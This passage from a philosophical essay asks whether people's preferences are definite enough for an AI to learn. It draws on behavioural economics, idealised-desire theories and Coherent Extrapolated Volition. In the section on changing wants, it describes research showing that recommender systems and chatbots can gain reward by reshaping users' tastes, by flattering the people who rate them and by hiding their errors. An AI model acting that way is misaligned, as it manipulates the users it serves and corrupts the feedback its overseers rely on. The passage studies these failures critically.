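But people can learn to be consistent without discovering a preference they already had. Take the woman who chose the safe bet but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $6. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. She is now $2 poorer and has no bet. She can avoid this by lowering her price for the long shot, raising her price for the safe bet, or choosing the long shot in the first place. Any of these stops the losses, so she can learn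 to make her answers agree without having any reason to think that one of them was right all along. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden have proposed the rival shaping hypothesis, that people in repeated markets adjust their valuations towards the prices they see.

The hypothesis also fits Ruth's case poorly. She has had years of practice at deciding when to put the phone down, with feedback every morning. If practice uncovers true preferences, her late nights should count as strong evidence that she prefers scrolling, and few of her friends would accept that. People also get hardly any practice at choices such as whether to have children.

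Oprea (2024) gives Plott's side better support. He asked people to value objects that were described much like lotteries but had a certain payoff, and found many of the same anomalies, often just as strong. Since these objects carried no risk, Oprea attributes many of the anomalies to the difficulty of calculating the value. Each object had a correct value, so people who gave a different one made a mistake. Wakker (2025) replies that Oprea's results support the standard accounts of how people distort probabilities and losses, and that complexity helps to explain these distortions rather than replacing them. But he too regards the patterns as irrational. If much of the inconsistency over bets is miscalculation, it reflects a flaw in the planner, and the reward function could still be perfectly definite.

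Miscalculation can't easily explain the road safety answers, because there was no correct total to work out. For bets, Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) suggest a middle position in *Preference Reversals*. They found that people take longer to choose between bets when the prices they later give contradict their choice. They explain the whole pattern by imprecise preferences and a tendency to overprice long shots. A person with an imprecise preference might value a bet at somewhere between $3 and $5, and the figure she gives depends on the situation, but she would never sell the bet for 10 cents. The experiments seem to establish at most this limited indeterminacy, which the wish for a small wedding also has.

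### The inner rational agent

The programs that correct for bias all assume that something definite is left when the bias is gone. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden challenge this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct people's choices picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and try to work out what the agent would have chosen without the shell. But psychologists explain choices by attention, memory, feeling and habit, and have found no inner agent with consistent preferences.

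Infante and colleagues describe a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice need be an error, even though the position of the food seems irrelevant. They imagine a version of Joe with unlimited attention, memory and powers of reasoning, but with the same feelings. He may still want cake more when it is in front of him. He has made no mistake in logic and has no false belief about cake, so there is nothing for better reasoning to correct. We can say that he ought to want the same thing wherever the food is, but we impose that requirement on him, and it doesn't determine whether he should want cake or fruit.

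Their criticism has less force against some corrections than others. We don't need to assume an inner agent to say that a man is wrong to expect tails after five heads, since a fair coin is still equally likely to land either way. The same is true if he thinks a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The criticism applies when removing an influence leaves no particular answer. If a random number has affected what a student offers for a keyboard, we can remove the number, but we still have to ask about the keyboard in some way, and every way of asking may affect the offer.

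An economist could reply that the inner agent is only a useful fiction, which nobody expected to find in the brain. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the inner agent a normative assumption like the others. The economist then has to justify it as a standard people should accept, and can't also claim to have discovered what those people wanted.

Sugden (2006) had already argued that people's considered preferences can't be the measure of what is valuable to them when those preferences are neither stable nor coherent. He proposed relying instead on their considered judgements about opportunity. Joe may have no settled view on cake and fruit, but he can sensibly want both to be available. This avoids much guesswork in a cafeteria. Ruth's case is harder, because she complains that the feed is constantly available.

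### When neither option ranks above the other

A person can also have a settled view that doesn't rank her options. Suppose a graduate is choosing between law and music teaching. She has thought about it for a year and doesn't regard either career as better for her. If she regarded them as equal, a small improvement to one should decide the matter. But when the law firm offers another £500 a year, she is no closer to a decision, even though she prefers law with the £500 to law without it. So she didn't regard the careers as equal, though she ranked neither above the other.

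Decision theorists call her preferences incomplete. Philosophers disagree about what this means. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Joseph Raz held that such options are incomparable. John Broome thinks it is vague which of them is better, just as it can be vague which of two men is balder.

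A simpler explanation is that one career is better for her and she can't tell which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely, because it concerns only how drinks taste to the person drinking them. Someone tastes coffee and tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea still doesn't taste better than the coffee. This is persuasive for drinks but less so for careers, because the graduate doesn't know what either life would be like.

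Whether the graduate's preference is indeterminate depends on which account is right. If Chang or Raz is right, it is a definite fact that she ranks neither career above the other. An assistant that reports this has described her correctly and completely, and more evidence would only confirm it. If Broome is right, there is no fact about which career is better, so her preference is indeterminate. Incompleteness alone therefore doesn't show that there is nothing to discover. It also doesn't show that her view was constructed when someone asked, since it may have been stable for months and come out the same however anyone asked.

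Choice data can hide an incomplete preference, because people have to pick something. In a 1975 experiment, Slovic had participants adjust pairs of options until they found them equally good, for instance two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs. When they later had to choose between the two, they tended to take whichever was better on the more important measure. A system trained on those choices would infer a clear preference between options the participants had made equal. If the graduate tosses a coin and becomes a lawyer, the system may also wrongly infer that she preferred law. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people have many goals that no common scale can measure, and that they do and should act as problem solvers rather than maximisers.

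### Wants that change

Even if a person always has a definite want that anyone can read perfectly, that want may change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that such change is enough to leave an AI system without a clear target, especially when the system can cause it.

To the usual states and actions, their model adds a variable, θ, for everything about a person's mind that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. When the system takes an action *a* in a state *s*, the probability of what comes next is

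*T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*),

so the action can change both the world and the person. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have.

They illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially hates the theories and scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Doing nothing scores 0, and the system has ten turns. If it always shows him the theories, his original self would score the result at −1,000 and his later self at +1,000. If Bob scores each turn as he is at the time, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

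Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts. The table shows how each rule applies when Bob starts out as his natural self.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Does it favour showing Bob the theories? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | Yes, if there are at least three turns | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
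| Final | Bob's at the end | Yes | Ignores everything he objected to earlier |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | No | Can hold him to views he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | What Bob's would have been without the system | No | Can't help him become better than he would have been anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how he develops | No | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
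| Myopic | Bob's now, ignoring the future | No | Misses harm that comes later |
| Privileged | That of one version of Bob, picked by the designers | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version's, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | No | Often only doing nothing passes |

Most people would side with Bob's original self, and several of the rules give the same answer. But those rules produce worse results in other cases. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the initial rule would keep him one, and would turn him back if he recovered. A system following the myopic rule would recommend clickbait, which pleases people briefly but makes them trust the system less afterwards.

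Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet, and if his assistant encourages him, he will become one and come to hate it. Under the initial rule, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, because his earlier self would have approved. So a system can have a reason to change someone even when it ignores what that person will later want.

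We also can't tell from the numbers which self's preferences should count. A child who hates piano practice but will love playing if her parents make her start could have exactly the same scores as Bob, yet in her case many people would side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues make the same point: changing the story can make the influence look desirable without changing the mathematics. To tell the cases apart, we have to judge whether the change came about in an acceptable way.

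Bob wants something definite at every moment, and the model already assumes complete knowledge of both reward functions and of how he moves between them. A system would still need a rule for which of his wants to serve, and more evidence about Bob wouldn't provide one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a uniquely correct rule. They also point out that people help friends whose wants change, in ways that most of us find acceptable, without such a rule.

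### Changing the person to fit the system

A system can change what people want without having bad intentions. Suppose the system that runs Ruth's feed is scored on how much she enjoys each evening. She likes long documentaries, which score 6 a night. The system could instead show her short clips, which would score 2 a night for the first ten nights and 7 a night once she had come to like them. Switching to clips would lose 40 points over those ten nights and gain one point a night afterwards, so it would raise the total score if the system planned more than fifty nights ahead. Over a year, the system would score 2,505 by changing her tastes and 2,190 by continuing to show her documentaries.

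Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for the real-time rule. They consider a person with two possible reward functions who can't change back once the system has changed her. If the changed person yields a higher score per step in the long run than the original one ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change her. Even a tiny advantage is enough, because over a long enough future it adds up to more than any fixed loss in score.

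Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon reliably removes the incentive. A short horizon rules out campaigns that take longer than the system can plan for, but a system that considers only the next click has no reason to avoid clickbait that annoys people later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning partly for that reason.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that common training methods resemble the rules in the table. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time comes close to the real-time rule. Chatbot companies come close to the final rule when they ask people to rate an answer after reading it, so a model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding its errors. These comparisons rely on simplifications. The examples are deliberately small and prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change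 people. Carroll and colleagues say only that known cases of flattery and clickbait are what one would expect if their argument were right.

They acknowledge an important limitation, which is that the people in their model, unlike real people, have no explicit preferences about how their own preferences change. Ruth might be glad if a friend's enthusiasm gave her a taste for opera, but furious to learn that her feed had trained her to like clips. A system that respected these preferences could treat the two changes differently even if she ended up equally pleased. But those preferences can change too, and over time a system might teach her not to mind being trained.

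*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a company's aims gradually become the user's own wishes and the system then appears only to serve those wishes. A system that knows which arguments work on Ruth in particular would be well placed to do this. The paper doesn't measure how much of this happens. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than single users, and examines how closely systems should follow current values when circumstances change and people influence one another. A system that matches today's norms very closely may hold a society to them after they have stopped making sense, much as the initial rule does to Bob.

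*Constructive Alignment* argues that a system that only satisfies expressed preferences can't be told apart from one that gets people to comply by shaping what they want. It therefore draws the most radical conclusion, that AI developers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target and take responsibility for how their systems influence them. The paper says people's values should develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. By this standard, Ruth's feed shouldn't train her to like clips, even if she would enjoy them. But whether she endorses a change on reflection may depend on when she reflects, what she knows by then, and how much the system has already changed her.

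## Does "what people would want on reflection" name one thing?

Ruth took a single calm afternoon to decide to keep some of her late Fridays, using only the facts she happened to know. With more facts or more time, she might have decided differently. So philosophers who appeal to what a person would want on reflection specify better conditions than any real afternoon provides. The phrase names one thing only if those conditions would lead her to one answer.

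### Correcting people in their own terms

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. He also imagines having no desire for pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it. In both cases, the person's actual desires are a poor guide to what would be good for them.

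An outsider could correct such people by appealing to a list of things that are good for everyone, but would then have to defend the list. Idealising is meant to avoid this. We give the woman the facts about her sweetheart and change nothing else about her, so that whatever she then wants is still her own want.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, warns that such examples make idealisation look easier than it is. One of his characters dotes on a robot puppy because he thinks it is conscious, and he only needs to learn a fact. Another, Harriet, has a sadistic desire for her colleague to fail and wishes she didn't, and no missing fact explains this conflict. To say what she would want on reflection, we have to decide which of these two desires to remove. Most people's wants also conflict somewhere, though less dramatically. An idealisation therefore has to supply information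 and also settle conflicts that the information may leave unresolved.

### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

The most careful accounts of what someone would want under better conditions come from philosophers. Most of them were defining what is good for a person, or what is valuable, rather than the word "want".

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, a person repeatedly brings all the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone influencing her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. If Ruth's desire to scroll would fade once she had properly recalled how her last twenty evenings on the feed felt, the desire is irrational. Brandt accepted that some desires might be too deeply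 rooted for any information to remove, and he counted those as rational, however they arose.

But information can change a person's desires in unhelpful ways. If Ruth knew everything relevant, she would know how the detective novel by her bed ends and would not want to read it, but that gives her no reason to stop reading it now.

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) avoids this problem by turning the informed person into an adviser. It defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without error. His *Moral Realism*, published the same year, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, but is dehydrated and would be made worse by it. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, though he might not want to drink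 any himself. Similarly, Ruth's adviser can recommend the novel without wanting to read it.

An adviser needs goodwill as well as knowledge. Sobel suggested in a 1994 paper that a fully informed adviser might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead. We could require the adviser to care about the person as she is, but that is a condition on the adviser's values, and full information was meant to make such conditions unnecessary.

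David Lewis gave a third definition in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Ruth at eleven o'clock desires the feed but wishes she didn't, so she doesn't value it in Lewis's sense. Lewis required less knowledge than Brandt or Railton did. As Sobel notes, Ruth would have to imagine accurately what an option would be like, but wouldn't have to know every truth about it.

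### Many ways to tell the truth

David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can affect people differently depending on how it is presented. Suppose Ruth drives to work, and sleeping too little makes her more likely to crash. She could learn this from a percentage, a graph, or an hour spent with a man who fell asleep at the wheel. None of these would mislead her, but they might well leave her with different desires.

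Brandt asked for the most vivid presentation of the facts, but there is no single best way to make a fact vivid, and vividness isn't always an improvement. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard describes someone who would lose all desire to dine in company if he vividly pictured what was going on inside the other guests' bodies. He would have a more complete picture of the dinner, but few people would say he had discovered that he never really wanted to eat with his friends.

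A defender of Brandt could reply that a desire counts only if it would survive every accurate presentation. This seems the right repair, and many desires would meet the condition. Ruth, for example, would want to avoid a crash whether she saw the graph or met the driver. But the repaired definition gives no answer where accurate presentations lead to different desires.

### More lives than one mind can hold

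The definitions also assume that one person could take in everything she needs to compare. Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted this in papers from 1994 and 1995. Suppose someone is comparing several lives to find which would be best for her. If we only describe them, she won't know what it is like to live them. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as she would a first kiss.

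We could make her forget each life before she starts the next and then restore all the memories at once. But it is hard to say what so many sudden memories would do to her, or why we should trust her judgement afterwards. Rosati added that personality influences what people notice and care about in a life. A contented hermit and a politician appreciate different things, and perhaps no single personality could fully appreciate both lives.

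A mind large enough to understand everything may no longer be much like the person it is meant to advise. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It recommends filling the world with complex patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines, for reasons it can compare only to happiness or abstract jazz. The real Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass. The giant mind tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

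These objections count against any attempt to rank every possible life, but they matter less for modest decisions. Ruth can imagine a Friday with her friend and a Friday asleep well enough to compare them, because she has had plenty of both. In 2009, Sobel still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being. But his and Rosati's objections limit how far anyone can extend "what she would want on reflection" beyond lives like her own.

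### Does improving a want presuppose a right answer?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions the motive for idealising desires. We check a watch's battery because there is a correct time, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to repair it. Enoch argues that the same holds for desires. If what is good for Ruth is independent of her desires, improving them makes sense as a way of finding out what is good for her, but they don't determine it. If her desires do determine it, there seems to be no reason to improve them except to avoid the embarrassing results her actual desires give.

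Sobel replies that there is a fact to get right, but that it concerns the options and not their value. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers make sure that the taster is equally hungry for each flavour, clean her palate in between and vary the order. They can do this without any view about which flavour ought to win. Similarly, if the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart would stop wanting to once she knew what the marriage would be like, she wanted the marriage as she falsely imagined it. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the theory would be unlikely to choose an ideal person whose wishes are so hard to discover.

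This answers Enoch where information is concerned. It justifies giving Ruth an accurate impression of both kinds of Friday, but it justifies making her calmer, cleverer or more consistent only if that helps her see what the options are like. It gives no reason to favour one of Harriet's two desires over the other, so Enoch's challenge still applies to the more ambitious idealisations. The ice cream test also works only if order effects, like the toothpaste, merely interfere with finding out which flavour someone prefers. If someone always preferred whichever of chocolate and vanilla she tasted first, varying the order would show only that she has no favourite.

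### Two orders, two answers

Something similar could happen to Ruth. Suppose two facts bear on whether she should keep up her Friday conversations, and she can imagine each vividly. One is what the conversations mean to her friend, who has nobody else to talk to in her new country. The other is what Saturdays are like for Ruth's partner, who gets up to find Ruth short-tempered and another outing cancelled.

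Whichever fact she considers first changes how she sees the other, though she believes nothing false either way. If she starts with her friend's loneliness, the bad Saturdays look like a normal burden of friendship. If she starts with the Saturdays, her friend's need looks like one more demand on someone already overstretched.

We can represent her leaning as a number, positive for keeping the Fridays and negative for giving them up. Each fact moves the number by 4 in the direction it supports if she is undecided or already leans that way, and by 1 if she leans the other way. She starts undecided, at 0, considers the two facts one at a time, and then goes over both again.

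| Order | After the first fact | After the second fact | After going over both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, then Saturdays | +4 | 4 − 1 = +3 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Saturdays, then friend | −4 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

She stays at +3 in one case and at −3 in the other, however often she reviews the facts. The two possible Ruths know the same things, have imagined them equally vividly and are equally consistent. Brandt's, Railton's and Lewis's conditions don't determine which Ruth's preference to follow.

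If she considers both facts at once, they cancel out in this example and leave her at 0, but the slightest leaning in either direction would take her to +3 or −3. Averaging the two endpoints also gives 0, which doesn't help the assistant, and the average depends on how we count facts. If we split the friend's situation into two facts, each worth half as much, four of the six possible orders start with a fact about the friend, and the average rises to +1.

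Arguing wouldn't help the two Ruths agree, though it sometimes changes real people's minds, because each already knows everything the other could tell her. Asking which of them approves of her own reasoning won't help either, because both do. If we say that Ruth should give each fact its proper weight, we need to know the proper weights, and deciding how much a lonely friend matters compared with a neglected partner is itself a value judgement.

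The most promising tiebreaker is Ruth's current view. She may already think that people shouldn't make decisions about their friends while dwelling on how tired they are. In that case, the further value judgement is her own. But she may have no view about the order, or her view may depend on which fact she thought of most recently.

If nothing of that kind decides it, what she would want on reflection for her Fridays is indeterminate, though she may still want something definite today.

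### Extrapolating everybody

The best-known proposal to build an AI system around idealised wants is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligent system should aim at and applies the idea to all of humanity. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, restates the argument that designers would face serious philosophical and ethical difficulties if they programmed in one moral theory, and so should build a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection.

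Yudkowsky asks what we would wish under four conditions. The first is knowing more. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense he wants box B. The second is thinking faster, which also covers thinking better. The third is being more the people we wished we were. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, so helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve. The fourth is having "grown up farther together", because people develop through contact with others and would turn out differently if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. Yudkowsky also wants the system to extrapolate and interpret people's wishes as they would wish it to.

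Unlike Brandt, Railton and Lewis, Yudkowsky planned for cases in which reflection gives no clear result. He names three problems. Spread is unpredictability in what someone would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now what she would come to want.

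The system acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. A firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The system needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the system should stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but it shouldn't make us eat more of it. Where extrapolations diverge because people haven't yet made some decision, the system leaves the options open and waits. If the whole picture is too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

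Under these rules, the assistant would presumably let Ruth decide about her Fridays, because her extrapolated wish has too much spread. That seems right but not entirely neutral, because at eleven o'clock on Friday the feed has to be either locked or open. If leaving the decision to Ruth means leaving the feed open, the assistant favours the impulsive Ruth over both reflective ones. To apply Yudkowsky's rule, someone has to choose a default for such cases.

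Yudkowsky declares his essay obsolete within the essay itself. He says that requirements for agreement might belong in a pleasant future society rather than in the system's starting design, where they could block a change to better rules. The starting design only has to work well enough to find out what people would want in its place. He accepts that different starting designs might lead to different outcomes, each best by its own standard, and that even a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect the result. He doesn't mind, as long as people end up in "a Nice Place to Live".

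This is a reasonable attitude for an engineer, but it concedes the philosophical point. If several outcomes would each pass as what humanity wants, then "what humanity would want" doesn't name one of them. The requirement that the outcome be nice also needs a source. If niceness is something all the outcomes have in common, Yudkowsky is relying on partial agreement between them. Otherwise, the requirement is a judgement he makes today.

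### Doubts about agreement

Joel Leibo and colleagues question whether reflection would lead people to agree. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they argue that people coexist mostly by following conventions about what is appropriate in a given place, role and situation. These conventions differ between groups and change over time, and people can follow them without first agreeing on values. In a 2025 paper, Leibo and several co-authors reject as doubtful and unnecessary the "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one ethics under ideal conditions.

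Their criticism concerns agreement between people, so it doesn't show that Ruth would reach more than one answer by herself. It also doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who never assumed that people would agree about everything. But if it is right, his system might be allowed to do very little. Conventions, however, can be terrible. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate partly so that a system would identify practices that seem normal now but will horrify people later, as slavery horrifies us. Someone who relies on conventions needs another way to criticise them.

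Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry more that idealised people might agree on something bad than that they would disagree. If idealised humanity approved of lies that make people happier, Yudkowsky's system would tell them. Kazeev and Phan would instead hold AI systems to accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, whatever anyone's extrapolated wishes turned out to be. They argue that these standards are useful for almost any goal, and that Yudkowsky already presupposes accuracy and competence when he asks what we would want if we knew more and thought faster.

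This position can't rest entirely on the usefulness of honesty, because a lie that makes someone happier is a case in which honesty doesn't serve the goal. Anyone who still forbids the lie is treating honesty as valuable in itself, or as a safeguard too important to suspend. Many people would agree with that, including many who have thought hard about it. But treating honesty this way gives up the original attraction of idealising, which was to correct people without bringing in values from outside.

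### Discovering or choosing

Carlsmith argues that any definition requires somebody to say which changes count as improvements. He imagines learning that a certain novel, which contains no false statements or bad arguments, would turn him from an altruist into an egoist. If reading it is part of becoming fully informed, his idealised self is an egoist, but if it is a kind of brainwashing, his idealised self should not read it. He can predict that after reading it he would be sure it had improved his understanding, but that doesn't settle whether he should read it.

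He considers three ways to pick the right procedure, and finds problems with each:

- **The facts alone.** Full information might seem to need no further justification. But facts don't say how much weight to give to simple principles against strong intuitions, or why a person judges better when calm than when angry.
- **The person's actual attitudes.** Ruth could reflect in whatever way she now thinks best. But she may be torn about that too, and her current opinion about how to reflect could be one of her mistakes.
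- **The person's idealised attitudes.** She could reflect in the way she would choose if she were idealised. But that is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what she would choose. Even a procedure that turned her into someone who cares only about paperclips might leave her delighted with the procedure.

Adding more checks doesn't end the search. If ten copies of a person thought about a question for a thousand years, and another ten spent a thousand years checking each step, one could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or another round of checks. In practice a person can stop when the answer is good enough, but defining what she really wants by an arbitrary stopping point makes her wants arbitrary too.

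Carlsmith concludes that people have to "actively create" themselves, often in the here and now, and can't only try to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions. He still treats idealised selves as possible advisers, whom a person can trust more or less. If a friend's idealised self turned out to be a villain like Voldemort, the friend would be free to reject it. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary, and this is the weakest part of his view. If no standard applies to the choice, it is hard to see how Ruth could choose badly, yet people who agonise over a decision like hers usually think that they could.

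His argument shows that facts alone can't determine which conditions for reflection are better, and that a person sometimes settles what she wants in the course of reflecting. It doesn't show that reflection is useless or that every question about it is open. If he is right, an assistant working out what Ruth would want on reflection will face some choices that it can't settle by computation. If Ruth doesn't make them, the assistant or its designers will.

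### Partial agreement

The best reply to this is that an assistant usually needs to know only what to do about a particular decision, rather than everything someone would want. For many decisions, every sensible way of reflecting may give the same answer.

The order in which Ruth considers the facts matters only when they are fairly evenly matched. Suppose that on a Tuesday the two facts are that the feed is mildly entertaining and that a short night ruins the next day. We can keep the numbers from her Fridays but make the second fact five times as weighty as the first, so that it counts for 20 rather than 4 when she leans its way, and for 5 rather than 1 when she leans the other way. If she thinks about the feed first, she goes to +4, and the second fact then brings her to 4 − 5 = −1. She now leans towards sleep, so when she goes over both facts again she reaches 1 − 20 = −19. She also ends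 at −19 if she thinks about the ruined day first. It can therefore be true that Ruth would want her Tuesdays back on reflection, even if there is no truth about whether she would want her Fridays back.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. But few of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did, even if those selves disagreed about other things. He adds that some people are bald even though baldness is vague. The same reasoning supports much of the ordinary use of "what people would want on reflection". Anthropic's document for Claude tells it to consider what kinds of reliance a user would endorse on reflection, and the clear cases don't depend on the details of the reflection. For example, hardly anyone would endorse having come to believe an elaborate conspiracy theory because a chatbot kept agreeing with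 them.

Agreement is also easier to trust when the reflection stays close to the actual person. Yudkowsky advises anyone helping a friend not to extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Ruth would accept the answer as soon as someone explained it to her, it matters little whether a far larger mind would accept it too.

A weakness of this reply is that the amount of agreement depends on which ways of reflecting we allow. If we allow hypnosis and relentless propaganda, Ruth could end up wanting almost anything, and no answer would be common to every way of reflecting. We exclude them because we think they corrupt people's judgement. That normative assumption is easy to defend, but it is harder to decide whether to exclude a persuasive novel or a very charming friend. Someone could also produce agreement on any question by allowing so few ways of reflecting that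 no disagreement remains.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that the case for deferring to an idealised self holds only for people who have no firm convictions yet. They gain if the different ways of reflecting agree and lose nothing if they don't. Someone who is already sure that she wants to be there for her friend has something to lose if an assistant reflects for her, happens to start with the Saturdays, and locks her phone on Friday night.

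## What happens when people do reflect?

Ruth reached two answers about her Fridays because an invented rule gave her first thought more weight than her second. Real people may be steadier, and researchers have tested this by recording their choices, giving them something to think about and asking them to choose again.

An experiment on reflection can show whether people who disagreed come to agree, whether each person settles on a lasting answer, and whether that answer depends on how they reflected. Agreement means little if everyone heard the same one-sided case. A lasting answer suggests that the person wants something definite, even if other people want something else. But if equally fair ways of reflecting lead the same person to different answers, there may be no single answer to find.

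### Arguing about the Allais choices

Many of these experiments use the Allais paradox. In the usual version, which Weber describes in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

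The conflict is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

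Under Savage's sure-thing principle, people should ignore any event in which both options give the same result, which in each choice means tickets 12 to 100. The other eleven tickets offer the same prizes in both choices, so anyone who plays safe in one should play safe in the other. Allais thought it was reasonable to play safe only in the first. There, someone who gambles could lose a fortune she could have had for certain. In the second choice, she will probably win nothing whatever she does, so an extra 1% risk hardly matters.

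When Allais put such choices to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage broke his own principle. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". But he had invented the principle, so his reversal is weak evidence of what other people would do.

In the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several such principles with business executives for about half an hour. Most of the executives' choices agreed with the principles either at the start or after the discussion (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*). Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally steered the executives.

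Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for violating it. When they chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet in the same session most of them followed the principle in the Allais problem.

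A study of 29 people making imaginary choices is weak evidence, but a replication about fifty years later, with 147 people and real money, had a similar result. Both arguments persuaded people, but they brought the group no closer to agreement. Before reading an argument, 60 people broke the principle and 87 followed it. Afterwards, 32 of the 60 followed it and 33 of the 87 broke it, so the number breaking it rose by one, to 61.

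The arguments did change how people broke the principle. At first, about as many people followed Allais's pattern as the opposite one, which was to gamble in the first choice and play safe in the second. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Nobody had read an argument for the opposite pattern, and few people may be able to think of one.

### Endorsing a rule before breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found much more support for the principles of rational choice. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between lotteries. Participants endorsed a rule by agreeing to let it choose for them. One rule, for example, was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. A participant who endorsed it might be paid according to the rule's choice of A over C. On average, about 85%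 of participants endorsed each rule. Only about 10% endorsed rules that required the opposite, so participants weren't just approving whatever they saw.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't endorsed it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant where her choices conflicted with a rule she had endorsed, and let her change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither.

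| Rule, in plain words | Endorsed it | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when it comes up again | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch because an option you rejected has gone | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
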